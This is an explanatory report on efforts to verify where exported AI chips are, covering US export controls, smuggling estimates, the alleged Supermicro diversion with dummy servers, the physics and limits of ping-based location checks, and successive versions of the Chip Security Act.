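# Commercial products for verifying where exported AI chips are

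## Why nobody can say where exported AI chips are

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia, an American company, designs for data centres. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips, mainly to keep them out of China, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them to Chinese buyers. Several companies now offer products that check where a chip is running after export. Most of them work by timing signals between the chip and servers at known locations. By the end of 2026 Nvidia was requiring specialist cloud companies abroad to run a tool of its own.

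The products address a gap in enforcement. An exporter knows who ordered a chip and where the first shipment went. Neither the exporter nor the US government has a reliable way to learn who has the chip after that, as the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, pointed out in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024).

### The export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers and enforces US export controls. Its October 2022 rules require a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, and in effect banned the sale of Nvidia's best products there. The rules cover chips above certain performance levels made anywhere in the world, provided they contain American components or the factory used American tools or software. They also cover re-export, so a company in Malaysia that lawfully bought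 a restricted chip still needs a US licence to send it on to China.

The list of restricted goods has changed repeatedly. In October 2023 Commerce added some consumer graphics cards and extended the licence requirement to dozens more countries that it suspected of passing chips on to China. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, which Nvidia had developed to comply with the earlier rules. It lifted that restriction in July, and China then limited H20 imports itself, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The United States later decided to allow sales of the H200. Tang and Tran, in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), judged that decision helpful to Chinese AI companies in the short term. The H200, released in March 2024, is an upgrade of the H100, which analysts use as a yardstick. The Institute for Progress (IFP) describes the H200 as the best chip of Nvidia's previous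 generation.

Nvidia's newer generation of chips, Blackwell, includes the B200. In 2025 the historian Chris Miller said in the Transformer newsletter article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that Blackwell chips were still banned and far better than anything China could make. That difference in quality creates a market for smuggled chips.

### One server's route to its user

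Suppose a factory in Asia makes several AI chips designed by Nvidia, and a server maker such as Supermicro, Dell or Asus builds them into a server, the metal box that slides into a data-centre rack. A distributor may then buy the server and sell it to a reseller, who sells it to the end user, the company or university that will run it. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described this chain in an interview with Tavenner (2026) for *Should We Track AI Chips?*. He said that every sale along it is an opportunity for smuggling, and that American investigators have trouble noticing a diversion or stepping in because the chips start their journey outside the United States. Diversion means moving an exported chip to a place or user that its export terms do not allow.

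Buyers can hide their identity when they order chips by using a shell company. Exporters check a buyer's name against the Entity List, BIS's list of blacklisted organisations, and a new shell company passes because it isn't on the list yet. CNAS observed that anyone can set one up in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it and add it to the list.

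Chips can also be smuggled after they are lawfully delivered to a third country. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, told Transformer that smugglers usually use a shell company or distributor in a place like Malaysia to relabel the chips and ship them to China. A shipment may contain a handful of chips or 10,000.

Even a server that has reached a data centre can leave again. CNAS describes a smuggler who ordered 2,400 chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then sent them to China. Cloud companies present a related problem on a larger scale. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg's reporting that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, whereas Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown that the other 50,000 went to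 China. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still looking into it.

The trade is fairly open within China, since selling these chips breaks no Chinese law. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the Washington research organisation C4ADS, found in Chinese government records that public universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. They paid $1.7 million for the chips, or about $30,000 each, as part of much larger contracts with companies that lacked credentials.

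The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires exporters to trace end users down the supply chain, and it has published warning signs for resellers and distributors to watch for. But enforcement among these intermediaries remains patchy, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026).

### How many chips smugglers have moved

It is no longer disputed that AI chips are being smuggled. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, who said in 2025 that there was no evidence of smuggling, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believes it is happening. How many chips are smuggled is far less certain.

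Tavenner cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. This is consistent with Epoch AI's April 2026 study, which has a central estimate of 466,000 and a 90% range from 211,000 to almost 1.1 million. Because a B200 can do far more computation than an older chip, Epoch AI also gives the total in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's value in this unit is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's. Epoch AI's central estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), which would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

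Epoch AI reached these totals by estimating the same flow of smuggled chips at both ends, as they left lawful supply chains and as they reached buyers in China. For the first estimate, it listed a dozen alleged cases from indictments and press investigations, totaling about 157,000 chips. It lowered that total because some allegations may be false, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment affects the estimate most and has the weakest evidence. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of diversion is detected, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for anything from 10% to 80% (a footnote puts the upper limit at 60%). Two of the cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for some 130,000 of the 157,000 chips, and the model allows for any number from zero to 50,000 for Megaspeed.

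Epoch AI made its estimate from the Chinese end by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one moves. It assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each handling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling without using sellers a journalist could find. The middle value was 700,000 H100-equivalents, against 530,000 from the export end. The published figure of 660,000 combines the two estimates. It is closer to the higher one, even though Epoch AI gave the export end more weight, because averaging two lopsided distributions pushes the middle value up.

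Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025) estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, and Epoch AI's figure for that year is 169,000. For 2025, ChinaTalk's model gives 216,000 chips and Epoch AI's gives 280,000. This agreement is less reassuring because the estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS model to count sellers.

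Customs records provide a more independent check on the route through Malaysia. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (September 2026) reports that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Two countries' trade statistics seldom match exactly, but it is hard to attribute a gap of $3.2 billion to clerical error. Far less diversion can be identified from individual records. Kondi searched Southeast Asian trade data for 2023 to 2025 and could identify 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth $13.4 million in all, or a few hundred chips at the price the Chinese universities paid. Kondi considers it almost certain that the true volume is higher.

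None of the totals includes chips outside China that Chinese customers rent over the internet. US rules generally allowed such rentals when Epoch AI published its study, and the chips would pass a location check.

### The dummy servers

BIS relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to overseas buyers to find diverted chips. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported on staff shortages at the agency in an article that CSET lists as *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026). The agency also has little information about where to send the staff it has. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told Reuters that BIS "has no idea which chips they should be targeting" once the chips are overseas.

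The largest prosecution so far suggests what documents and visits can miss. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a sales manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor with conspiring to divert servers to China. The account below comes from the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, and most of it remains allegation.

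Between 2024 and 2025, a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers. The defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false records that named Company-1 as the end user, and the manufacturer approved the orders internally based on those records. The servers went through Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. Servers worth at least $510 million took this route between late April and mid-May 2025.

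When the manufacturer audited Company-1 in August 2025, the group had already put thousands of non-working replica servers where the real ones were supposed to be. Some of the replicas were used again for a Commerce Department inspection. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras filmed the contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, and a broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, which they then stuck on the replicas and their boxes. The indictment dates this staging to December 2025 and accuses Sun of lying to the Commerce officer during the inspection, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report.

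Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, the sales manager has not appeared in court, and Supermicro is not a defendant (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

The authorities eventually uncovered this scheme, and BIS had put a hold on shipments to Company-1 well before the indictment became public, but many servers had gone before the hold began. The false records held up because the buyer was part of the fraud and would have confirmed everything in them. The audit took place about three months after the $510 million worth of servers had left, and an auditor who matches serial numbers against a list checks only the stickers. A replica has no working chip, though, so it cannot reply to a message.

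### What it takes for a chip to answer

Location products start from that last fact, and they depend on a few technologies that recent AI chips largely already contain. One is the device key, a secret number stored in the chip that the chip uses to sign messages. A bank card similarly uses a secret that never leaves the card to produce a new code for each purchase, so a thief who copies the printed card number cannot make a second working card.

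A chip can use its key to produce an attestation, a signed statement about its identity and the software it runs that an outsider can check. Some online games use attestation to prevent cheating. Before a player can join, a security component in the player's computer must provide a signed statement about the software running on the machine.

Confidential computing refers to hardware features that isolate a computation from the machine's owner and can attest to it. Similarly, a bank owns its vault, but its staff cannot read what a customer keeps in a safe-deposit box. This isolation matters for location checks because the software that responds to them runs on a machine held by the buyer, who may be the smuggler.

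Round-trip time is the time between sending a message to a device and receiving its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round-trip time is *t*, the device is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. For example, if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the device is within 1,500 kilometres. Signals in real networks travel more slowly than light in empty space, so the device is usually much closer than this limit.

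A location product has to check both the signature and the timing of each chip's reply to show whether that chip is where its seller said it would be, which the stickers in Company-1's warehouse could not show. A signed reply could come from anywhere in the world if it isn't timed, and any computer near the server that sent the request could return a quick reply without a signature.

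## The 2024 designs for locating a chip by signal delay

In April 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne. The paper proposes checking both the signature on an exported chip's reply and how long the reply takes. Trusted computers at known places around the world, called landmark servers, would time the replies. The method is called ping-based location verification, after the ping, a short message that network engineers send to measure how long a reply takes. Most of the later commercial products use some version of this method.

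By 2024, computer scientists had been estimating locations from internet delays for more than twenty years. Many of their methods were meant for cloud storage customers who wanted to know whether a provider had secretly moved their data to a cheaper country. Smuggling networks and governments are stronger opponents than a provider trying to cut costs, and IAPS warned that much of this research had never considered such opponents.

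### One exchange, step by step

A check on a single chip runs as follows:

1. The landmark server generates a random number, sends it to the chip and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its device key and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the timer when the signature arrives.
4. The server checks that the signature matches both the number it sent and the chip that is supposed to be replying.
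5. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

The random number has to be new each time and impossible to guess. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) explains that if the server repeated a number, a smuggler could store the chip's reply, move the chip, and send the stored reply when the number came up again. Someone who could predict the numbers could also collect signatures in advance.

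The server also has to time the signed message, because any nearby computer could answer a separate ping. The check works only if the device key stays secret, since a thief who extracted it could sign messages from anywhere.

Because the server does the timing, nobody has to trust the chip's clock. But most AI chips cannot run the exchange on their own. An unsigned follow-up to the IAPS report, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips* and based partly on interviews with seven academics, assigns the networking to the ordinary processor in the same machine as the AI chip. That processor should only pass along the AI chip's signatures. If it could produce them itself, the owner could copy that ability to a computer in another country.

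In the follow-up, each landmark server repeats the measurement about 20 times and keeps the fastest result, since congestion can slow a message but not speed it up. The follow-up also notes that data-centre firewalls normally block such messages, so the chip's owner has to let them in. An owner can therefore defeat the check by disconnecting the chip. Burga argues in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) that the check would still help investigators, who could concentrate on the chips that had stopped replying.

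*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for adding secure processors to AI hardware, describes the reverse arrangement, in which the device contacts the landmark server and times the reply itself. The device could then report that it is in a permitted area without revealing where. In this version, outsiders do have to trust the device's clock and software.

### From milliseconds to kilometres

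Let *t* be the round-trip time, *p* the time the chip spends processing and signing the message, and *v* the speed of the signal. The signal travels for *t* − *p* in all and covers the distance *d* twice, so

*d* ≤ *v*(*t* − *p*)/2.

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The chip can therefore be up to 100 km away for each millisecond of round-trip delay. The strict limit, set by the speed of light in a vacuum, is 150 km for each millisecond of delay. Using the fibre speed narrows the area where the chip could be, but it assumes that nobody has sent the signal part of the way by radio or by laser through the air, which are faster than fibre.

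The server cannot observe *p* directly, so it can safely subtract only the shortest time the chip could need. Suppose the server subtracts 2 milliseconds (ms) for signing, but a smuggler gets the chip to sign in 1 ms. The server then underestimates the length of fibre to the chip by 100 km. Tee and Happel mention overclocking, running a chip faster than its rated speed, as one way to speed up signing.

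A chip that is supposed to be in Singapore might reply to a Singapore server in 3 ms. Even if signing took no time, the chip must be within 300 km at fibre speed, or within 450 km under the strict limit of the speed of light in a vacuum. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a round trip would take at least 26 ms through fibre and a little over 17 ms through a vacuum. The chip therefore cannot be in Shenzhen, but it could be in Malaysia or on a nearby Indonesian island.

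If the same chip took 30 ms to reply, it might be in Shenzhen, or in Singapore on a poor connection, so a slow reply does not show where the chip is. A quick reply rules out places too far away for a signal to make the round trip in that time.

With several servers, each reply time shows that the chip is within a circle around one server, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. But one well-placed server can be enough for export controls, because the authorities mainly need to know that the chip isn't in a forbidden country.

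IAPS illustrated this with real ping times between data centres but did not test any chips. Its example has a landmark server in Osaka and a Japanese company that has bought a controlled chip. If the chip were in Tokyo, the round trip would take 9.3 ms, which would put the chip within 933 km of Osaka and make a location in China implausible. If the company had resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the round trip would take 48.5 ms. The chip could then be anywhere within 4,848 km of Osaka, an area that includes much of China, so an investigator would have reason to ask questions.

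Those figures use fibre speed. Under the strict vacuum limit, the radius for the Tokyo chip grows to 1,400 km. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so the honest owner in Tokyo would fail the check. After informal trials with real ping times, IAPS guessed that the vacuum limit might fail to clear chips with honest owners in more than half of cases.

### Why chips look farther away than they are

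Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York passed through Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, and travelled 11,050 km instead of 7,500 km. Delays on some shorter routes are far more distorted. The round-trip times below come from IAPS, and the limits follow from the formula with no allowance for processing time.

| Route | Round-trip time | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at vacuum speed | Actual distance |
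|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka–Tokyo | 9.3 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km | about 400 km |
| Osaka–Shanghai | 48.5 ms | 4,848 km | 7,272 km | about 1,360 km |
| Seoul–Shanghai | 356 ms | 35,600 km | 53,400 km | about 870 km |

A reply that takes 356 ms could come from anywhere on Earth, since no two places are more than about 20,000 km apart. Seoul gets a slightly faster reply from Bratislava than from Shanghai, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far away.

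Slow connections are a problem for the method mainly in permitted countries. Inside China they do little harm, because a smuggled chip that looks even farther away still fails. According to the unsigned follow-up, internet providers in places with less developed networks may send even domestic traffic through another country. The equipment that connects a machine to the wider internet also adds delay, about 5 ms according to earlier work cited in *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016), which describes a similar check for websites. If all of that delay falls within the round trip, it adds 500 km to the radius at fibre speed.

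The follow-up would calibrate the landmark servers to correct for local conditions. Each server would ping others at known distances, and the results would give a curve of the greatest distance to expect for each delay, covering about 95% of the measurements. Calibration makes the circles smaller and clears more chips that are where they should be, but each circle becomes a statistical estimate instead of a physical limit.

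Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, found with rented GPUs that the number of landmark servers near the chip makes a large difference. They used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices at listed locations. For a B200, 169 devices replied. The nearest had a round-trip time of 0.79 ms, which at fibre speed put the chip inside a circle of 79 km radius around it. Combining the circles from the different devices gave a location within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named. One device reported a time that was impossibly short for its listed location, which was wrong, and the calculation discarded it.

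No reliable measuring device was as close to a V100, an older Nvidia chip. The smallest circle had a radius of 298 km, and the estimate was accurate only to within 270 km. In an earlier attempt with a machine in Sofia, Alpay and Alpay obtained times to just 30 landmarks. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and the test accepted both Sofia and Reykjavik as possible locations.

These measurements cover only the network half of the method, because the GPUs did not sign the timed messages with a device key. Variation in signing time would widen the estimate further and could hide some of the extra travel time if a smuggler moved the chip farther away.

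### A chip near a border

The Polish city of Gdansk and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad are about 100 km apart. Suppose a chip is registered at a data centre in Gdansk and a landmark server is in the same city. To rule out Kaliningrad, the server must receive the signed reply within 1 ms at fibre speed, or 0.67 ms under the strict limit, plus whatever it can safely subtract for signing. The best time Alpay and Alpay recorded, 0.79 ms, would pass at fibre speed but fail under the strict limit. With another 5 ms of delay from local network equipment, the circle would stretch well into Belarus.

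Moving the server doesn't help distinguish Gdansk from Kaliningrad. From a site 200 km west of Gdansk, a signal's round trip would take at least 2 ms to Gdansk and 3 ms to Kaliningrad. The difference is still 1 ms, and the longer route has more congestion and equipment, which can add delays of that size.

IAPS proposed placing more servers near such borders and setting a firm time limit, so that any chip slower than the limit counts as unverified. That would protect against a smuggler in Kaliningrad, but an honest owner in Gdansk may have to explain many slow replies. The method can tolerate more delay elsewhere. Seoul, for example, is about 600 km from Qingdao in China, which allows 6 ms at fibre speed. IAPS thought that North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe would need only a few servers each.

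### The claim of 50 miles

Supporters of location checks sometimes say the method locates a chip to within about 50 miles. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page, gives this figure but cites no test for it. Burga gives a more cautious range of tens to hundreds of miles, and IAPS gives 10 to 1,000 km depending on the technique and the landmarks.

A single server can guarantee that a chip is within 50 miles (about 80 km) only if the signal travels for no more than 0.8 ms there and back, assuming fibre speed. The server therefore has to be in or near the same city as the chip and have a direct connection to it. The B200 that Alpay and Alpay rented narrowly met this standard, and the V100 missed it by a wide margin.

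The follow-up cites two research projects that reduced errors to around 100 km (62 miles), one with 80 landmarks in Europe and the other with 450 in the United States. It gives the European result as a median, so half of the errors were larger. Fifty miles therefore fairly describes good results in well-connected regions, but an exporter couldn't promise that accuracy for every customer. No independent test of the figure using signed replies from exported chips appears to be public.

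### Why delay can be added but not removed

A smuggler with a chip in Shenzhen can delay its replies, but this only enlarges the circle around each server, which still contains Shenzhen. To pass as a chip in Singapore, it would have to reply to the Singapore server within a few milliseconds, and the signal's travel alone takes 17. A faster computer would not help, because the chip cannot sign a number before the number arrives.

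GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026), published by a company that sells location checks, calls it physically impossible to make a chip appear closer to a server than it is. That is true if the key is safe and the server applies the strict limit, but not if the server assumes a slower signal. Internet traffic covers ground at an average of about four-ninths of the speed of light, or 133 km per millisecond. At that speed, a reply from Shenzhen, 2,600 km away, would take about 39 ms. Over a direct private fibre line it could arrive in 26 ms, and a server calibrated to the slower speed would place the chip only some 1,730 km away. The designer has to choose between a strict limit that many correctly located chips fail and a looser one that lets a smuggler make a chip appear somewhat closer than it is.

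If the system calculates a single most likely location instead of outer limits on where the chip could be, a cheater can also shift that location by delaying replies to some servers more than others. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment in which Gill and colleagues shifted the apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

In *CPV* (2015), Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot designed a check in which adding delay makes it harder for a user to fake a location. They meant the system, Client Presence Verification, for web services such as online gambling sites, which must block users from certain places. The user claims a location, and the service picks three servers that form a triangle around it. The servers measure the delays to the user and to one another, and treat each delay as the length of a line.

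Lines from a point inside a triangle to its corners divide it into three smaller triangles, whose areas add up to the area of the whole. If the point is outside, the three areas add up to more than the whole. Delaying the replies makes the lines appear longer, which usually makes the total too large or produces lengths that cannot form a triangle. The servers repeat the test many times and accept the claim if enough rounds pass.

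Abdou and colleagues tested the system with computers in the United States and Canada. It rejected 1,749 of 1,803 false claims (97%) when the user was more than 200 km from the claimed location. The smallest area it could confirm was about the size of a circle with a radius of 400 km, which would be enough to separate Singapore from Shenzhen but would not be useful in Gdansk. The trials were also on a continent with good networks, whereas much of the concern about smuggling is in Southeast Asia.

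### Satellite positioning and internet addresses

Satellite positioning is much more precise. A GPS receiver can usually locate itself to within 3 to 100 metres. But civilian GPS signals are not encrypted, and a receiver will accept imitations from a nearby transmitter. IAPS cites researchers who built a working attack for about $200, and a University of Texas team that steered an $80 million yacht off course while its instruments showed nothing wrong. An attack would be even easier for the owner of a smuggled chip, who would control everything around the receiver.

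AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) notes that an AI chip has no GPS antenna and that satellite signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre. The unsigned follow-up does suggest a use for Galileo, the European satellite system, which can send signals that a receiver can authenticate. Data centres near a sensitive border could install antennas and combine the satellite position with the signal-delay measurement. IAPS was warier of protected satellite signals in general, because an attacker might record them and play them back.

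Internet addresses are easier to falsify. Commercial databases list a probable location for each address, and websites use them to decide which country a visitor is in. Anyone can get around this with a virtual private network (VPN), which passes traffic through a computer elsewhere so that the website receives that computer's address. A smuggler in Shenzhen could rent a server in Singapore and report its address as the chip's. The server would not defeat a timed check, because the random number would still have to travel to Shenzhen for the chip to sign it, and then back.

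Phones often find their position from nearby wifi networks and mobile masts. This method has the same weakness as GPS, because the device reports signals that someone else can imitate. IAPS mentions that an attack on this kind of system was demonstrated for less than $120.

### What the method was expected to cost

In 2024 IAPS estimated that the system would need several dozen landmark servers at most and would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. In a footnote that it called extremely tentative, it estimated that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At the top of those ranges, 40 servers would cost $380,000 in the first year and $260,000 in each year after that, so $1 million would last about three years, with little left for writing the software, which the footnote does not include.

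IAPS also thought the chips would probably need only a software update, not new hardware, because Nvidia's H100 already had the security features to hold a key and sign messages. James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer who works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, told AI Frontiers in May 2025 that he didn't think the update would be much work for Nvidia. But IAPS left the details of the signing open, including where to store the keys and how the chip and the server should identify each other.

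Other researchers disagreed about how close the technology was. The survey *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), published that July, listed locating AI hardware as an open problem. In December, CNAS said that country-level location checks could be implemented immediately, but that the security features of commercial chips would need considerable strengthening against well-funded attackers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated the method highly feasible, but estimated that it would take two to four years and called its precision relatively low.

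The US government acted before there was agreement. Burga reports that in early 2025 BIS made one type of export authorisation available only to buyers who could show that their chips had stayed in the approved country, and named delay-based checks as one possible way to show this.

Later cost estimates are higher. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, estimate under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. They credit these numbers to the 2024 IAPS report, but the yearly figure does not appear there. At the highest running cost IAPS assumed, $2.5 million would pay for about 385 servers, so the two estimates may describe networks of very different sizes.

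Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version had by then worked on H100 chips. They also stress that the method cannot track a chip that is still in its box, because a chip must be installed, switched on and connected before it can reply. If a server disappears between the factory and the data centre, the method will reveal the loss only when the server's chips fail to check in.

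## The Chip Security Act and what it would require, May 2025 to December 2026

In early 2025 few exporters had a reason to pay for location checks, because no US law required them. Members of Congress proposed the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require such checks. Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced it in the Senate. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led the House version. By early December 2026 Congress had not yet passed the bill, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill.

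The original bill would have required location checks, guaranteeing a market for the companies that sell them. Its sponsors later replaced that requirement with a broader one that on-site audits could also satisfy.

### The text of May 2025

The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days after the bill became law to require that every covered chip be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before it was exported, re-exported, or transferred within a foreign country. Chips already installed abroad would have been exempt unless their owners re-exported or transferred them.

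The text identified the covered products by their numbers on BIS's list of controlled goods, chiefly 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. It made no exception for chips meant for outside data centres, so it would also have covered the consumer graphics cards that Commerce added to the controls in 2023.

Exporters could have chosen how to verify location, because a "chip security mechanism" could be software, firmware (low-level software built into a machine), hardware or a physical device. Signal timing was the obvious candidate, but a vendor with another method could have competed. Every company exporting covered chips would have had to buy or build a location product.

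Export licence holders would also have had to tell BIS promptly if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was not at the location given in the licence application, that it had gone to a different user, or that someone had tampered with it. Tampering included attempts at spoofing, which means making a chip appear to be somewhere it is not.

Commerce would then have had a year to study further mechanisms, including checks on what a chip is computing and ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The latter could include a kill switch, which disables a chip remotely. If Commerce judged any of these mechanisms appropriate, it would have had to require them within two years of finishing the study.

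The bill did not itself require kill switches, as Transformer pointed out in 2025. But Chinese authorities were by then asking about the security of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia responded publicly that its chips contained no kill switches or backdoors.

### How the 2026 versions differ

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from Bill Huizenga's office. A week earlier, prosecutors had announced the Supermicro indictment, which described dummy servers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the case had given the effort new urgency.

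*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a critic who says they have no legal background, quotes the main provisions of the committee's text. In June, Huizenga filed a further revision for the House defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The table compares the original with these two later versions.

| | May 2025 | 2026 |
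|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | All chips and computers with the listed classification numbers | Only those designed or marketed for data centres (June) |
| Main requirement | Location verification on the product | Any mechanism that reliably shows whether the product has gone to a "destination of concern" (March and June) |
| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days | One year (March and June) |
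| When companies must report to BIS | On credible information of diversion or tampering | Whenever the mechanism fails to rule out diversion (compulsory in March, optional for Commerce in June) |
| Further mechanisms | Commerce must require any it finds appropriate, within about three years | Commerce may require them, within about four years (March and June) |
| Kill switches | Commerce must study ways to modify smuggled chips | The Act does not direct Commerce to require them (June) |

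The March text sets a much lower threshold for reports than the May text. Under the May text, a licence holder whose chip stopped replying could have waited for credible information about what had happened before reporting. The March text would require the company to report the silence itself after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. That would address smugglers who defeat a location check by unplugging the chip, but it would also produce reports about honest customers with slow connections. The June version lets Commerce decide whether to impose any such duty.

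In another respect, the duty became narrower. The May text covered a chip that stayed in the right country but went to the wrong user. The later versions address diversion to a destination of concern, which the June text defines as any country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and any other country Commerce adds.

The June clause on kill switches also mentions geofencing, or making a chip stop working outside a permitted area. Under the clause, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functionality. This is weaker than a ban, and Commerce would keep its other powers under export-control law. However, the June text no longer includes the study of ways to modify smuggled chips.

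If the June version became law on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress on possible mechanisms by late July 2027 and propose rules by late September. The main requirement would apply by the end of December 2027, six months later than under the original text. Further mechanisms might not follow until the end of 2030. Rehman considers these periods far too long given the pace of AI development, and assumes, without offering evidence, that industry pressure lengthened them. The periods are upper limits, so Commerce could move faster.

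Commerce would also have considerable freedom to require less. The committee's March version required chips to be secured "to the maximum extent practicable", but the June version changed this to "to the extent consistent with" the recommendations in Commerce's own report. The June version would also let Commerce waive any requirement if it found that the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security interests, and that its existing powers could not deal with competition from foreign chips not covered by the rules. Commerce would have to send Congress a quantitative justification 30 days before any waiver.

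### What the change means for vendors

The word "outfitted" in the May text implied something in or on the chip. The later versions require only that a chip be "secured by" a mechanism, which could be a person with a clipboard. The June version gives four options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a company with its headquarters in the United States, one of its subsidiaries, or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable
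- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server
- any other mechanism that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern

The bill calls the statements in the second option attestations, but they come from companies and are unrelated to the signed messages that chips produce. Rehman also counts about four options in the March text. The broadening had begun by July 2025, when a draft substitute that circulated in the U.S. House of Representatives listed periodic on-site audits.

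Commerce would choose among the options, and the June version would let it set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could accept written statements from a large American cloud company with data centres in Malaysia but demand signal timing from a local competitor that bought its chips through a reseller. American companies would have to certify that they kept continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Those that could might never need a location product, which would remove some of the largest potential customers from the market.

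Ping-based verification gained by becoming one of the few techniques the bill names, whereas a vendor with a different technology would have to persuade Commerce under the fourth option. The narrower question also suits the method, which can often rule out China without showing which permitted country a chip is in. The May text required reports when a chip was not at the location in its licence application, which could have called for more precision than signal timing usually provides.

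Vendors whose products need new parts in or on the chip would be worse off under the June version, because it would not direct Commerce to mandate a location mechanism that requires physical changes to hardware. Chip designers would be responsible for complying, rather than the factories that make their chips. A designer such as Nvidia could supply its own software instead of buying from a vendor, if Commerce accepted that software.

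Both the original and the June version would allow but not require Commerce to keep a record of where each exported chip is and who is using it. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory, to help enforce the controls and because it could later help verify an international treaty. A compulsory record would also favour products that can update it automatically, since auditors can report a chip's location only when they visit.

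### The weakness of periodic audits

Rehman objects mainly to the word "periodic" in the audit option. A company that knows when auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment before they arrive, so Rehman wants random or very short-notice visits alongside scheduled ones, as in nuclear inspections. The bill neither forbids nor requires surprise visits, and an exporter who had to arrange audits would find scheduled ones easier.

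The Supermicro case supports the objection, since the group allegedly had time to relabel its dummy servers before a Commerce inspection. Less notice would have made relabeling harder, but it might not have helped the manufacturer's own auditors, because the dummies were already in place when they came.

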